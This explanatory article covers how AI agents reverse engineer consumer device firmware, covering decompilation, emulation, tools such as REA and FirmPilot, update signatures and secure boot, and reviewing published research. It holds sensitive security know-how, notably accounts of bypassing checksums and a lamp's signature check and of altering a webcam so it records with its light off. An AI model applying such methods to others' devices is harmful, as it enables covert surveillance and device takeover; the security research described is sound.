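# AI reverse engineering of device firmware: security risks and owner control

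## What firmware is and how people analyse it without the source code

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Webcams, routers, televisions and robot vacuum cleaners all depend on it. Manufacturers rarely publish its source code, the readable text that their programmers wrote, so outsiders have to work out how a device works from the finished product, which is called reverse engineering. Until recently this was slow work for specialists, but AI agents (language models that carry out a task over many steps by running tools and reading the results) have made it much faster. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes one owner who had the AI model Claude reverse engineer the consumer electronics in their home. Claude ran for a few hours per device, mostly unattended. Faster reverse engineering can help an attacker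 find a way into a camera, but it can also help the owner keep the camera working after the manufacturer stops supporting it.

### Inside a Wi-Fi camera

The US standards agency, NIST, defines firmware in its glossary as programs and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, that cannot change while they run. This fits older products better than current ones, because most consumer devices now keep their firmware in flash memory, which holds its contents without power but can be rewritten by the manufacturer with an update.

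The Ezviz C6N, a cheap motorised indoor camera that sends video to a phone, is an ordinary example. Genova (2025) took one apart for a master's thesis in Turin, *Vulnerability Assessment of Low-Cost IoT Devices*. The camera has 64 MB of working memory and an 8 MB flash chip, which holds about as much as two or three phone photos. The manufacturer divided the flash into nine regions. One holds the bootloader, the small program that starts first and sets up the hardware. The largest, at nearly 5 MB, holds the main application, which includes the code for streaming video, turning the lens and installing updates. Another holds a stripped-down diagnostic system, and another stores the settings, certificates and device identity that have to survive a power cut. When the owner plugs the camera in, the bootloader copies the application from flash into working memory and starts it.

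Someone with physical access to a device can often read the contents of its flash memory, change them and write them back. Rapid7's *Flashrom to Hexedit to Root* (2025) describes a training exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in which visitors did this to a smart camera and gained full control of it.

### The camera, the app and the server

People often say "the camera" when they mean one of three separate pieces of software. The firmware runs on the camera itself. The companion app runs on the owner's phone, sends the camera the Wi-Fi password during setup, and later displays the picture. The third piece runs on the manufacturer's servers, and the buyer never gets a copy of it.

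Genova logged where the C6N camera's traffic went during setup and use. Heavy flows to Milan were probably video. The name of an address in Dublin suggested that it handles logins and configuration, and other traffic went to a storage service in Hangzhou. These are guesses based on names and traffic volumes, because the app accepts only certificates it already knows, which prevented Genova from decrypting the traffic. The app can also connect to the camera directly over the home network, so video does not always have to pass through the manufacturer's servers.

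For many devices the app is the easiest part to study, as Mandel and colleagues point out, because free tools turn Android apps back into readable code, which shows the messages the app sends to the device. Firmware takes more work. An analyst can study the server only by sending requests and looking at the answers, which show what the service does but not how. Even a complete understanding of the firmware therefore leaves a gap wherever the camera relies on the server.

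### Single-purpose firmware, real-time systems and embedded Linux

Firmware also varies in how much of an operating system it contains. *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* (Muench, Stijohann et al., 2018) classifies devices this way because the operating system determines how a device responds to errors.

The simplest devices have no operating system. Their firmware is a single program that repeatedly reads a sensor or button, works out a response and acts on it. Wi-Fi cards and GPS receivers work like this. A chip running this kind of firmware can also sit inside a larger product. The C6N's flash, for example, has a region reserved for an auxiliary controller, though Genova found little or nothing in it.

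A real-time operating system adds a scheduler that runs several tasks and keeps their response times predictable. The core of FreeRTOS, a common one, takes only 6 to 10 KB. The C6N runs a similar system called RT-Thread. The operating system and the application are usually compiled into one block of code, so this kind of firmware can look much like the simplest kind to an analyst.

Embedded Linux is a cut-down version of the system that runs most servers. It needs more memory, but it comes with networking and drivers and stores its contents as separate files. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) says a single firmware image contains hundreds or thousands of files, including programs, scripts, settings and web pages. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 58% of connected devices use Linux-based firmware. The files make an analyst's work easier because many have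 meaningful names and the scripts are plain text.

Products of the same type can contain different kinds of firmware. Muench and colleagues name IP cameras as typical of the specialised embedded systems, and the C6N is an example. But the firmware of the TP-Link Tapo C200, an IP camera that costs under 20 euros, has the layout of embedded Linux. In *TP-Link Tapo C200*, the security researcher evilsocket (2025) unpacked it into a bootloader, a kernel and a compressed file system.

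### From source code to the device

Programmers write most firmware in C or a related language, on an ordinary computer. A compiler then translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the device's processor carries out. *SoK* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a large study of firmware for small chips, describes what happens next. The compiler first produces a file in a standard format, with labels that give each function's name and starting point. Before shipping, the manufacturer removes the labels, leaving a raw block of bytes called the firmware image. It may also compress or encrypt the image and split it into parts. No standard governs these steps, so each company can invent its own format. The factory writes the image to flash, and later versions arrive over the internet as updates. Some devices accept an update only if it has a valid digital signature, a value that only the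 holder of a secret key can produce.

Suppose a programmer writes a function called "check_password", with a comment explaining why it pauses after three wrong attempts. The shipped firmware image contains neither the name nor the comment, only instructions that compare two runs of bytes, count something up to three and wait. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 405 studies, lists other losses. Loops and conditions become jumps between instructions, and a data structure such as a user record survives only as arithmetic on memory addresses. The compiler also rearranges code for speed and merges some functions into others, so the machine code may not follow the original order.

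A decompiler turns machine code back into approximate, readable source code. It cannot restore the original, because many different source texts could have produced the same instructions. Its output is meant to behave the same way as the original, with placeholders for the original names. The idea dates from the 1960s, when programmers wanted to move software between incompatible computers. The commercial Hex-Rays decompiler made C-like output the norm from 2007, and in 2019 the US National Security Agency released its own tool, Ghidra, as free open-source software.

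### Reading the code, running it, and imitating the device

An analyst first needs a copy of the firmware. Many manufacturers post updates for download. When they don't, the firmware may be in the device's phone app, or the analyst can capture it during an update or read it from the flash chip.

Static analysis means examining that copy without running it. The analyst first has to work out which processor family the code is for and which memory address it should be loaded at. With the C6N, using the wrong address meant that many of the links between code and text were missing in Ghidra, and Genova had to work out the right address from evidence in the image. The analyst then looks for something recognisable, such as an error message or a number that only a well-known encryption routine uses, and follows references from there, naming each function after working out its purpose. In principle,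 this can cover all the code, including parts that rarely run. It is less reliable for determining whether a suspicious path can really occur, since that may depend on values that exist only while the device is operating. Encryption can prevent static analysis altogether.

Dynamic analysis means running the software and observing what it does. An analyst can use a debugger to pause a program and inspect its memory, which shows whether a suspected function handles a given message. This gives reliable results for the inputs the analyst tried, but no information about others. To test more inputs, testers use fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program many malformed inputs and monitors it for crashes.

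Fuzzing works better on a desktop computer than on a camera. When a program on a PC corrupts its own memory, the operating system often stops it immediately. Muench and colleagues showed that embedded devices often keep running with corrupted memory and no outward sign of it, and may fail much later or not at all. A camera that runs for a week of fuzzing without crashing may therefore have corrupted its memory many times. Each clean restart can also take minutes, and buying fifty cameras to test in parallel is expensive and takes up space.

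Analysts usually get around this with emulation. A program on an ordinary computer imitates the device's processor and enough of its other hardware for the firmware to run. The analyst can then inspect everything the firmware does and restart it at any time. In tests by Muench and colleagues, full emulation with added checks caught every input that corrupted memory and ran faster than the physical device.

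Firmware is hard to run under emulation because it is written for particular hardware and can stall when that hardware is missing. Hong and colleagues found that the firmware of TP-Link's TL-IPC43AN sat in an endless loop under emulation because it was waiting for one small marker file. Creating the file by hand fixed the problem, but somebody had to find the cause first, and the next device will get stuck on something else. Li and colleagues surveyed 24 emulation tools for small chips and ran those they could on 4,571 real firmware images. Only 34.5% of the images could be fuzzed by at least one tool. In those, testing reached about 10% of the code on average, and many of the reported crashes were artefacts of the emulation.

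Emulation that may not match the real device is a poor basis for calling the device safe, but it can still be good enough for finding flaws. Cisco's security research group, Talos, wanted to test an industrial gateway whose chip blocked debugging. Its researcher emulated only the part of the firmware that handles one network protocol, accepting that it might not behave exactly as it would on the device. The researcher found flaws that could knock the gateway offline, and the manufacturer has since fixed them.

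### Why the work stayed with specialists

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) describes how 16 practitioners, all with at least three years' experience, repeated a recent job while sharing their screens. They all began with an overview of the program, and 15 of them listed its text strings and its calls to system functions. They then scanned the parts that looked promising for familiar patterns and ran small experiments to test specific guesses, using what they learned to guide further scanning. They used mostly static methods early on and mostly dynamic methods at the end.

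The original jobs had taken between several hours and several weeks. The sixteen participants chose which work to show, so these times can't give an average, and only two had picked firmware. Fourteen renamed variables by hand as they went along, and nobody read more than about 50 lines of code one by one. Most had to carry findings manually between their static and dynamic tools. One of the two firmware analysts relied almost entirely on reading the code: "I can't run this binary. It's on a cheap camera." Emulating it was probably possible but would have taken too long to set up.

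Experience mattered so much because devices differ widely. Consumer products use several incompatible processor families, and documentation may not exist. Genova found no public datasheet for the C6N's main chip and had to infer its probable family from secondary sources. Physical access can also be difficult. An external reader could not make reliable contact with the C6N's flash chip because of where it sat, so Genova had to extract the contents another way. A mistake can also permanently ruin the device, which Genova demonstrated by deliberately overwriting a router's flash.

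Most owners could therefore change a device only if an expert had already done the hard part and packaged it as a tool. OpenWrt, a free replacement for router firmware, supports nearly 2,300 devices, and according to Mandel and colleagues, a reverse engineer had to examine the firmware of every one. Much of this work is reading, naming and cross-checking text, which a language model can do, but it can't do the physical steps, such as opening the case and finding the right contact.

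### Vulnerability, exploit, CVE number and end of support

Most software bugs are merely annoying, but some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a device do what its security rules should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The same vulnerability may allow both a mild exploit and a severe one, and demonstrating the mild one does not prove that the severe one is possible. For example, evilsocket found a memory-handling flaw in the Tapo C200 that let anyone who could reach the camera over the network crash it without a password, but did not seriously investigate whether an attacker could also use the flaw to run their own code.

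That flaw is CVE-2025-8065. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that numbers each reported flaw so that people know they are discussing the same one. Approved organisations assign the numbers, and some of them are manufacturers. TP-Link is allowed to number flaws in its own products and also advertises having fewer CVEs than its competitors, which evilsocket calls a conflict of interest. Even without that conflict, the count would be a bad measure of safety because it depends on how many flaws people looked for and reported. A camera that nobody has examined may have no CVEs.

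End of support is the date after which a manufacturer no longer fixes a product's software or runs the services it needs. Fixes and services can stop at different times, so a camera might go without security fixes for years while its server keeps running. Weber ended both at once for its June smart ovens on 22 September 2026. It shut down the servers, and remote control, live video and software updates stopped.

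## How an AI agent analyses firmware

### Machine learning before language models

Researchers applied machine learning to compiled code for years before language models could read it, usually for one narrow task at a time. For function matching, they trained a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that the same source code compiled for different processors gave similar lists. An analyst who knew of a flaw in a common library could then search thousands of firmware images for the flawed function, even though the images contained no function names. Other models, trained on many functions that still had their names, predicted the missing ones. Such a model might produce a name indicating that a function checks a password.

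Researchers built classifiers to look for flaws directly. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) traces this work through systems such as VulDeePecker (2018) and Devign (2019). Their developers trained neural networks on fragments of code, or on graphs of how data and control move through a program, to predict whether code was vulnerable or which type of flaw it had. The analyst got a label or a score, but still had to work out what was wrong and whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

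Language models can describe a suspected flaw and suggest an input that might trigger it. They have general knowledge of software libraries, network protocols and common programming mistakes, so nobody has to supply it again for each device. An AI agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and reverse engineering consists largely of such choices.

### The working loop

A user gives the agent a file and a goal, such as a camera's firmware and the task of finding out how the camera checks a password. The agent runs a decompiler on a promising function and guesses what the function does. Then it looks for evidence for or against the guess, such as the error messages the function prints or the code that calls it. If the evidence supports the guess, the agent records it, usually by naming the function, which makes the functions that call it easier to read. If not, it tries another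 guess.

Agents often connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other software. An agent with access to several tools can transfer findings from one to another, a task that most practitioners in the study by Votipka and colleagues did by hand.

The website of REA, an open-source project that connects agents to decompilers, has a small example that explains why Windows Calculator shows 220 when someone enters 200 + 10%. The machine code compares a number with two fixed values, which stand for multiplication and division, and takes a different path if either one matches. The path for addition contains the number 100 and a call to an unnamed function, which turns out to divide. The instructions multiply the first number by the percentage and divide by 100, so 10% means 10% of 200. None of these steps is hard, but a mistake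 in any of them would make the answer wrong, and firmware contains far more code than this example.

Bajaj and colleagues used the same loop to look for vulnerabilities in operating systems, web applications and the firmware of small devices. With firmware, they first told the agent to identify the open-source projects that the manufacturer had probably built in, such as networking code. Manufacturers often ship an old or slightly altered copy of such a project, so the agent checked whether the project's known flaws were still in the device. It also searched the public source code for new flaws. In both cases, it then had to check in the firmware that the device could reach the faulty code.

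Consulting the public version helps because it still has the names and comments that the firmware image lacks. When the researchers skipped this step and the later testing, and just told the agent to point out vulnerabilities, its guesses were hard to confirm and often wrong.

The quality of the decompiled code also affects the agent's results. Bajaj and colleagues, studying Windows drivers, found that agents raised fewer false alarms when the decompiler identified data structures correctly, and proposed better hypotheses when functions had meaningful names. They therefore had a language model rename the variables and functions first, using the older task of guessing names as a preparatory step. They also told the agent to work out the driver's general purpose, and where flaws might lie, before reading the code closely. Without this step, agents fixated on patterns common in all decompiled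 code and sometimes ignored what the driver was for.

Models were poor at finding flaws in the drivers' machine code without a decompiler. But in one run on a closed-source Apple driver, the decompiler was accidentally switched off, and the agent still found problems using a simpler tool that lists machine instructions.

### Checking a guess against the device

A language model can explain a wrong guess as fluently as a right one. A longer explanation adds little evidence, because the model bases it on the same reading of the code that produced the guess. The behavior of a running device provides evidence that doesn't depend on that reading.

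In an example from Bajaj and colleagues, an agent found constant, blank keys in the Bluetooth code of a firmware image and reported a flaw in the encryption. The suspicion was reasonable, since anyone can guess a blank key. The researchers insisted on a test, so the agent examined Bluetooth traffic captured from the device. The traffic was unencrypted, and the firmware's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys, so the agent withdrew the finding. The lack of encryption may itself be a weakness, but it was not the one the agent had reported. Without the test, the agent might never have discovered its mistake, as the researchers observed that agents could not pinpoint vulnerabilities correctly unless a person required validation.

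Some answers can be checked exactly without a device. For example, the REA project showcases a function from the 1996 game DX-Ball that works out whether a sound should come from the left or right speaker. The reconstructed source code gave the same results as the original in 3,205 test cases, and when compiled it reproduced all 63 bytes of the original function. A confident but mistaken account of the function would have failed that test. However, the test shows only that the reconstruction is faithful, and a perfect copy would include any security flaw in the original.

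The Windows drivers were hard to run in a test environment, so Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and calculates whether any values could lead to the suspicious code. This ruled out many of the agents' hypotheses, for example where an agent had overlooked a length check in another function. Most of the hypotheses were false alarms, and a person still had to sort through those that remained.

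Even a test on running software can mislead if the setup differs from real use. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a demonstration of each on a local copy. Many of the reports were still false alarms, partly because some attacks worked only under test conditions. Tests on an emulated camera could produce false alarms for the same reason.

### Reverse Engineer Anything

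Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) made this way of working widely known in October 2026. It is free software that a user adds to a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. When the user asks how a program feature works, the agent investigates by calling REA, which runs the appropriate analysis tool and returns the results.

REA relies on Ghidra, IDA, Hopper or a newer tool called Kuna to decompile machine code. For firmware, it first uses Binwalk or Unblob, two established unpacking tools, to divide an image into regions and extract the files, then passes the extracted programs to a decompiler. REA does some simpler jobs itself, such as reading JavaScript applications and the headers of program files. The language model interprets the output.

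REA itself connects these parts and adds working instructions for the agent and a standard way of recording evidence. PyTorchKR's *REA* (2026), a Korean introduction to the tool, explains that each result has an identification number and that the record separates observed facts from inferences and unknowns. Users can therefore trace a claim back to the code more easily, though an inference may still be wrong. The analysis runs on the user's computer, but the results go to the company that provides the language model. LLNL's *OGhidra 3*, a similar tool from a US national laboratory, can instead use a model on the user's computer.

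The project spread very quickly. Socket's *rea-agents*, a page that tracks the software package, showed 419 weekly downloads in August 2026. REA had fewer than 10,000 GitHub stars on 6 October and more than 110,000 by 12 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *一周 10 万星，AI「逆向一切」，但大家不要过于兴奋*. Koebler's (2026) *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* put the count at more than 342,000 on 20 October, and by 24 November REA's project page showed 445,800. Users can star a project with one click, so star counts measure attention better than use.

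Koebler connects the craze with a wave of people altering their own devices, including picture frames, baby monitors and dozens of televisions. One person gave Claude Code the model number of their parents' television. The person said the agent found the television on the home network, removed 25 of the manufacturer's software packages and wrote a new home screen in an afternoon. This kind of job may need little or no decompiling, and Koebler does not report that the person used REA.

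Several specialists were unimpressed with REA. Elias Bachaalany, co-author of a textbook on reverse engineering, called it hype and listed older tools that did the same thing, according to an article in 华尔街见闻. Open-source connectors for Ghidra and IDA had appeared in 2025. The developer Maurice Heumann achieved one of the best-known results of the period without REA. He ran more than a dozen agents in parallel on a shooting game, using an official connector from the makers of IDA. The agents turned 99% of the game's functions back into C++ source code, and 83% of those compiled to exactly the same bytes as the original. The article concludes that REA's real novelty is its easy setup, which brought in people who had never used a decompiler.

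People disagree about how well such agents can analyse programs whose makers have scrambled the code. One security blogger quoted in the article thinks the strongest protections still defeat the agents, while others argue that scrambling only slows them down. Nobody in the article claims that agents can recover software that runs only on a company's servers.

It is also unclear how much REA adds to a capable agent. Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026) reports a test on a simple app in which an agent with only screenshots did almost as well. This is probably weak evidence about firmware, because a router has no screen and most of what it does is invisible from outside.

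### FirmPilot and firmware that won't start

REA's firmware functions are all static, meaning they unpack and read an image but don't run it. Running it is harder. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which agents find and supply whatever the firmware needs to start.

Besides the hardware, the settings that a real device keeps in flash memory are also missing, and the network connections may have different names. Fixing one problem often exposes another. For example, the operating system may start, but the web server stays off because the setting that should turn it on doesn't exist.

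FirmPilot runs the firmware in an emulator, saves the startup log and checks whether the emulated device responds over the network. A search agent looks for relevant documentation, public code and forum posts, but cannot change anything. A planning agent decides what to repair and in what order. Three more agents handle startup files, saved settings and network connections. They can only propose changes in a fixed format, which ordinary software checks and applies before restarting the firmware. A change counts as progress only if results from the next run support it. With one ASUS device, FirmPilot rebuilt 198 settings and the web server started, but nothing answered web requests when the settings agent was left out.

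Shen and colleagues tested FirmPilot on a public collection of Linux firmware from nine manufacturers of routers and other network equipment. The collection lists 10,913 images, but 880 of the download links no longer worked, which left 10,033. FirmPilot had at most 40 minutes and three rounds of planning for each image. The researchers compared it with FirmAE, an established tool that applies fixed templates, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, under the same time limit. Claude Code received the same firmware, logs and basic tools as FirmPilot, but not its division into roles or its fixed formats for changes.

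| Share of 10,033 images | FirmAE | Claude Code | FirmPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to a basic network check | 39.3% | 7.3% | 71.9% |
| Responded to a web request | 25.5% | 5.4% | 52.4% |

A login page or a redirect counted as a response to a web request. The number of images that responded rose from 13 to 396 out of 1,394 for the manufacturer Ubiquiti, but reached only 39 out of 301 for AVM. On an older set of 1,122 images, FirmPilot's lead over FirmAE was much smaller, at 82.2% against 79.4%. FirmAE's templates suit those images well, so the agents seem to help most with devices that the templates don't cover.

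Claude Code did worse than the fixed templates while processing about 291 times as much text per image as FirmPilot. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's models. Shen and colleagues state that all agents in the evaluation ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, apparently including Claude Code. The comparison is better evidence that a clear division of work helps a given model. A stronger model might need less division, and even in this test Claude Code, a general agent, succeeded on 231 images where FirmPilot failed.

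The researchers also replaced each agent in turn with a fixed rule. Replacing the planner stopped 2,472 of the 5,256 successful images from responding to web requests, and replacing the settings agent stopped 2,003. Replacing any one of the other three agents stopped more than 1,500. These figures leave out any images that started only under the simpler version, so they may overstate each agent's value.

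A response to a web request also doesn't show that the emulated device behaves like the real one, particularly where the agents had to infer the settings. Existing security tools could still work on the recovered images, and the researchers reproduced 193 of those tools' findings by hand. Of these, 163 involved exposed logins rather than flaws in the code. Nearly half of the collection was not recovered. Most of these images failed while running, and others could not be unpacked or used a processor that the system couldn't handle. FirmPilot also does little to imitate specialised hardware, which may limit its use for a camera with a motorised lens.

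### Where agents still need people

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. Bajaj and colleagues reached this limit even though the firmware they analysed was small. They had the agent keep notes and then divided the work among specialised agents, such as one for Bluetooth and one for GPS, so that each dealt only with its own part. The notes alone were not enough because agents did not always update them or keep them consistent.

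Tools also take up space in the agent's context window. Some REA users complained that its tool descriptions soon filled the window, and the project now sends shortened descriptions by default. A decompiler still saves space overall. Bajaj and colleagues found that without one, the agent was less effective on firmware because of its context limit.

An agent that loses context can miss flaws without the user noticing. It may form ten hypotheses and drop some untested because it relied on an outdated note or no longer has the relevant information in its context. The user normally sees only the final report. Bajaj and colleagues warn that a dropped hypothesis could have pointed to a critical vulnerability, so an agent's failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that a device is safe.

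Agents also need people for physical work. To check its suspicions about Bluetooth, the agent asked the researchers to buy a sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, and recommended brands and models. It then needed someone to handle the hardware so that it could install the sniffer's software. Once someone has connected a device, an agent can send it messages and read the replies for hours without help.

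*Cracking Firmware with Claude*, by the security company Bishop Fox, looks at a different limit, the agent's judgement. The company's researchers gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an encrypted firmware image for a SonicWall virtual network appliance and told it to decrypt the image. The agent had no documentation of the format, but it succeeded, repeating work that a senior researcher at the company had previously done by hand.

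The company judged Claude to have senior-level skill but junior-level autonomy. Claude already had the technical knowledge that a junior researcher would have to learn, but it could pursue a wrong approach with complete confidence and did not reliably notice when it was stuck. At one point it kept repeating a failing method until the researchers suggested another. Later, they asked a question that got it past a second obstacle.

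Bishop Fox acknowledges that its setup helped the agent. The researchers knew that a solution existed, whereas someone studying an unfamiliar device may spend weeks on a problem that has none. They also gave the agent decrypted files from another version of the appliance, and they say the task would have been impossible from the encrypted image alone. They argue that a serious attacker would have such files too. That may be true of this product, but it doesn't follow that an agent can decrypt any firmware.

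How much supervision an agent needs depends on the task. Claude needed little with the household devices that Mandel and colleagues describe, but later models have got stuck on harder problems. Bajaj and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn a flaw in the Linux kernel into an exploit for a Google reward programme, and the agent was stuck on one obstacle for two days. A human expert then found a way around it using an unrelated part of the kernel, and the agent completed most of the remaining steps with some further corrections. Neither team used Mythos or Fable 5, the Anthropic models that Bajaj and colleagues describe as specialised for security, so these tests may understate what an agent can now do alone.

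## How devices decide which firmware to run

An agent that has worked out how a device's firmware operates can often write an altered version. Whether the device runs it depends on the checks the manufacturer built in. Some devices accept any file in the right format, while others check their software every time they start. Stronger checks make it harder for an attacker to take over a device, but they usually also make it harder for the owner to change it.

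### No check, or only a checksum

*Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) describes a D-Link camera that requested the latest firmware from a web service and received a download link, all over an unencrypted connection. The service supplied neither a checksum nor a signature for the file. Someone who could intercept the traffic could therefore have substituted their own firmware, although the paper presents this only as a theoretical attack.

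A checksum, a short number computed from a file, lets a device detect accidental damage to the file. Suppose a firmware file consists of the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the checksum is their sum, 54. The manufacturer puts 54 at the end of the file. If a bad cable turns the 7 into a 9, the device gets a total of 56 instead of 54 and rejects the file. This is useful because a damaged update can leave a device unable to start.

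Now suppose an attacker changes the 7 to a 9 on purpose. The attacker can also add up the numbers, so they replace the 54 with 56. The device finds a match and installs the file.

Real checksums use more complicated arithmetic, and some manufacturers use cryptographic hash functions, which make it extremely hard to find two files with the same hash. An attacker can still change the firmware, though, by computing a new hash and putting it in the file. A hash protects against deliberate changes only if the correct value comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter.

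With devices like these, the main obstacle used to be the work of understanding them, most of which agents can now do.

### Signatures checked during an update

A digital signature depends on a secret. The manufacturer creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and puts the public one in every device. It uses the private key to produce a signature for each firmware file, and the device uses the public key to check that the signature fits the file. In the example above, the attacker can still change the 7 to a 9 and work out the new total, but can't produce a valid signature for 56. (Real signatures cover a cryptographic hash instead of a simple sum. Otherwise the attacker could raise one number, lower another, and keep both the old total and the old signature.)

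Reverse engineering the device doesn't reveal the private key, because the device doesn't contain it. An AI agent therefore has no direct way to sign its own firmware, however well it understands the code, and has to find a way around the signature check.

A valid signature shows who approved a file, not whether the code is safe. *CROSSCON* (2024), which describes a security system for connected devices, notes that updates often bundle libraries from several developers and that a signature doesn't guarantee anything about what the code does. Attackers have also misused manufacturers' own credentials. In the ShadowHammer attack on ASUS, cited in *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), they distributed tampered firmware under a valid certificate.

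The check also has to cover every file that can affect the device. Chen and colleagues studied the update procedures of 200 Linux-based devices from 23 vendors and found five previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in a popular IP camera that lets owners add their own scripts. The camera checked script files less strictly than the main firmware, so a malicious script could compromise the device. The researchers attribute over half of the update-related flaws reported from 2020 to 2024 to similar customisation features. They sorted the reports automatically, so the exact share is uncertain.

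If a device checks its firmware only during updates, someone can bypass even a complete check by changing the flash memory in another way, as visitors to the DEF CON exercise did with a smart camera. The device then starts the altered firmware without checking it.

### Signatures checked at every start

Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. It needs a starting point that software can't change, usually a small program fixed in the chip. This program checks the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then checks the operating system. For Android devices that support this feature, the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires each stage to check every byte of the next before running any of it.

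Secure boot makes it hard for an attacker to change a device permanently. The attacker may still break into the running software, but a restart should remove or expose any change to the operating system. Copperhead's *Verified boot*, which describes the protection in a security-focused version of Android, says that a factory reset should remove even malware that has gained full control.

However, the original flaw remains. Copperhead notes that an attacker can leave something in the user's data that exploits the system again after each start. A camera that runs for months without a restart could also stay infected throughout.

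Secure boot also depends on how well the manufacturer handles its keys. Visinescu (2024), in *On Almost Signing Android Builds*, reports that consultants at the security company NCC Group sometimes find devices whose makers signed the software with publicly known private keys. Such a device can carry out every check correctly and still accept an attacker's software.

Someone with the device and a soldering iron can even replace the chip that holds the checking code. Chromium's *Developer Mode*, a design document for Google's Chromebook laptops, estimates that this could take as little as five minutes, based on videos of people taking electronics apart quickly. The document says that Google cannot prevent this attack, but that it is unlikely to be used against large numbers of devices.

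### Protection against old versions

Old firmware still has a valid signature, so if version 4 fixes a serious flaw, an attacker may be able to install version 3 and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by making the device refuse versions older than a stored limit. The update system in *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) compares timestamps and rejects any file older than the installed one.

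The paper also describes a case that this comparison misses. If a device has been in a drawer and still has version 2 when the latest is version 4, an attacker can offer it version 3, which is newer than the installed version but still has the flaw. To make this harder, the proposed system starts each update with an encrypted request and accepts a reply only until a deadline. Devices with old firmware are common. *CROSSCON* cites an analysis of more than a million connected devices whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average.

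Rollback protection can also disable a device if the manufacturer applies it carelessly. Some Android phones keep the previous system in a second storage area in case an update fails. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, such a phone must confirm that the new system works before raising the minimum version it accepts, because otherwise rollback protection would block the previous system.

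Rollback protection also stops owners from returning to an earlier version if an update removes a feature they liked. Chen and colleagues found that commercial manufacturers such as Cisco and TP-Link generally provide rollback protection and automatic updates but allow little customisation. OpenWrt, the free router firmware, allows extensive customisation but has neither rollback protection nor automatic updates.

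### Schlarp's test of five peripherals

*Everything I own, owned* (2026) describes how Schlarp used Claude Opus 5 to reverse engineer five devices on and around a desk. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies Schlarp as a senior security engineer at Amazon.

Schlarp usually gave the agent the firmware and the manufacturer's update program, and let it communicate with the connected device as long as it changed nothing. The agent had to document the firmware, write its own update program, find hidden functions and work out which protections the device had. Schlarp then chose what to try next. The whole project took two weeks of evenings, with about 13 hours of agent work, excluding long idle periods, and 98 prompts, including one-word messages telling the agent to continue.

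| Device | Agent hours | Prompts | Protection | Altered firmware run on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Checksum | Yes: recording light stayed off |
| ASUS ROG Swift PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Checksum | No |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 | 32 | None effective | Not reported |
| Elgato Cam Link 4K video capture device | 1.5 | 10 | None | Not reported |
| Elgato Key Light Mini lamp | 2.4 | 10 | Signature, checked only during updates | Yes: device name changed |

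Schlarp found no effective barrier to altered firmware on the first four devices, but the evidence is strongest for the webcam. The agent wrote a tool that changed the setting for the recording light, corrected the checksum and installed the altered firmware. The camera then recorded with its green light off. The update could be installed without anyone touching the camera.

Schlarp wanted to remove the monitor's reminder to run "pixel cleaning", which appears after eight hours of use and cannot be turned off. The agent read the firmware, found the code responsible, and concluded that the monitor would accept a changed version. Schlarp has not tested this by installing one, because the monitor was expensive and a mistake might ruin it. The conclusion is plausible, but the agent could have missed a check that would reject the changed firmware.

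The agent wrote a working update program for the capture device while Schlarp slept. This shows that it understood the update procedure, but Schlarp doesn't report installing altered firmware on this device or the microphone. Another weakness of the microphone is that it accepts commands from the computer with practically no authentication, and these commands can change many of its internal settings without new firmware.

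The lamp was the only device that checked signatures. It connects over Wi-Fi and accepts commands from anyone on the same network, so Schlarp thinks signing made sense there. Elgato makes both the lamp and the unprotected capture device, which connects by USB, so the company may have judged the lamp to be at greater risk.

The lamp checks firmware signatures during updates, while the rest of its software is still running. The agent found a flaw that let anyone on the network change the lamp's working memory without a password. This was enough to disable the check without breaking the signature method. Schlarp then installed an unsigned version of the firmware that changed only the lamp's name. Properly implemented secure boot would have rejected the altered firmware at the next start, but the memory flaw would have remained.

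The agent spent less time on the lamp than on the unprotected microphone, so the signature check doesn't seem to have added much work. But the goals differed between devices. Five products belonging to one security engineer are also too small a sample to establish how common these weaknesses are. Schlarp shared the findings with the manufacturers.

Schlarp welcomes the chance to improve hardware this way but now assumes that any device attached to a computer could contain a firmware implant. Schlarp also worries that self-spreading malware could use the same methods. Some browsers let websites communicate with USB devices if the user agrees, and Schlarp warns that one careless click could therefore let a website permanently alter certain devices.

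### What a recording light can prove

In Schlarp's webcam, the same firmware controls the camera and its light. Anyone who can replace the firmware controls both, so the owner can't tell from an unlit light whether the camera is off or running altered firmware. This webcam also tilts downwards when it isn't recording, which gives an attentive owner another clue. The microphone's mute light is also unreliable, because a command can turn it on or off whether or not the microphone is muted. Another command can disable the touch panel, so the user can't mute the microphone on the device itself.

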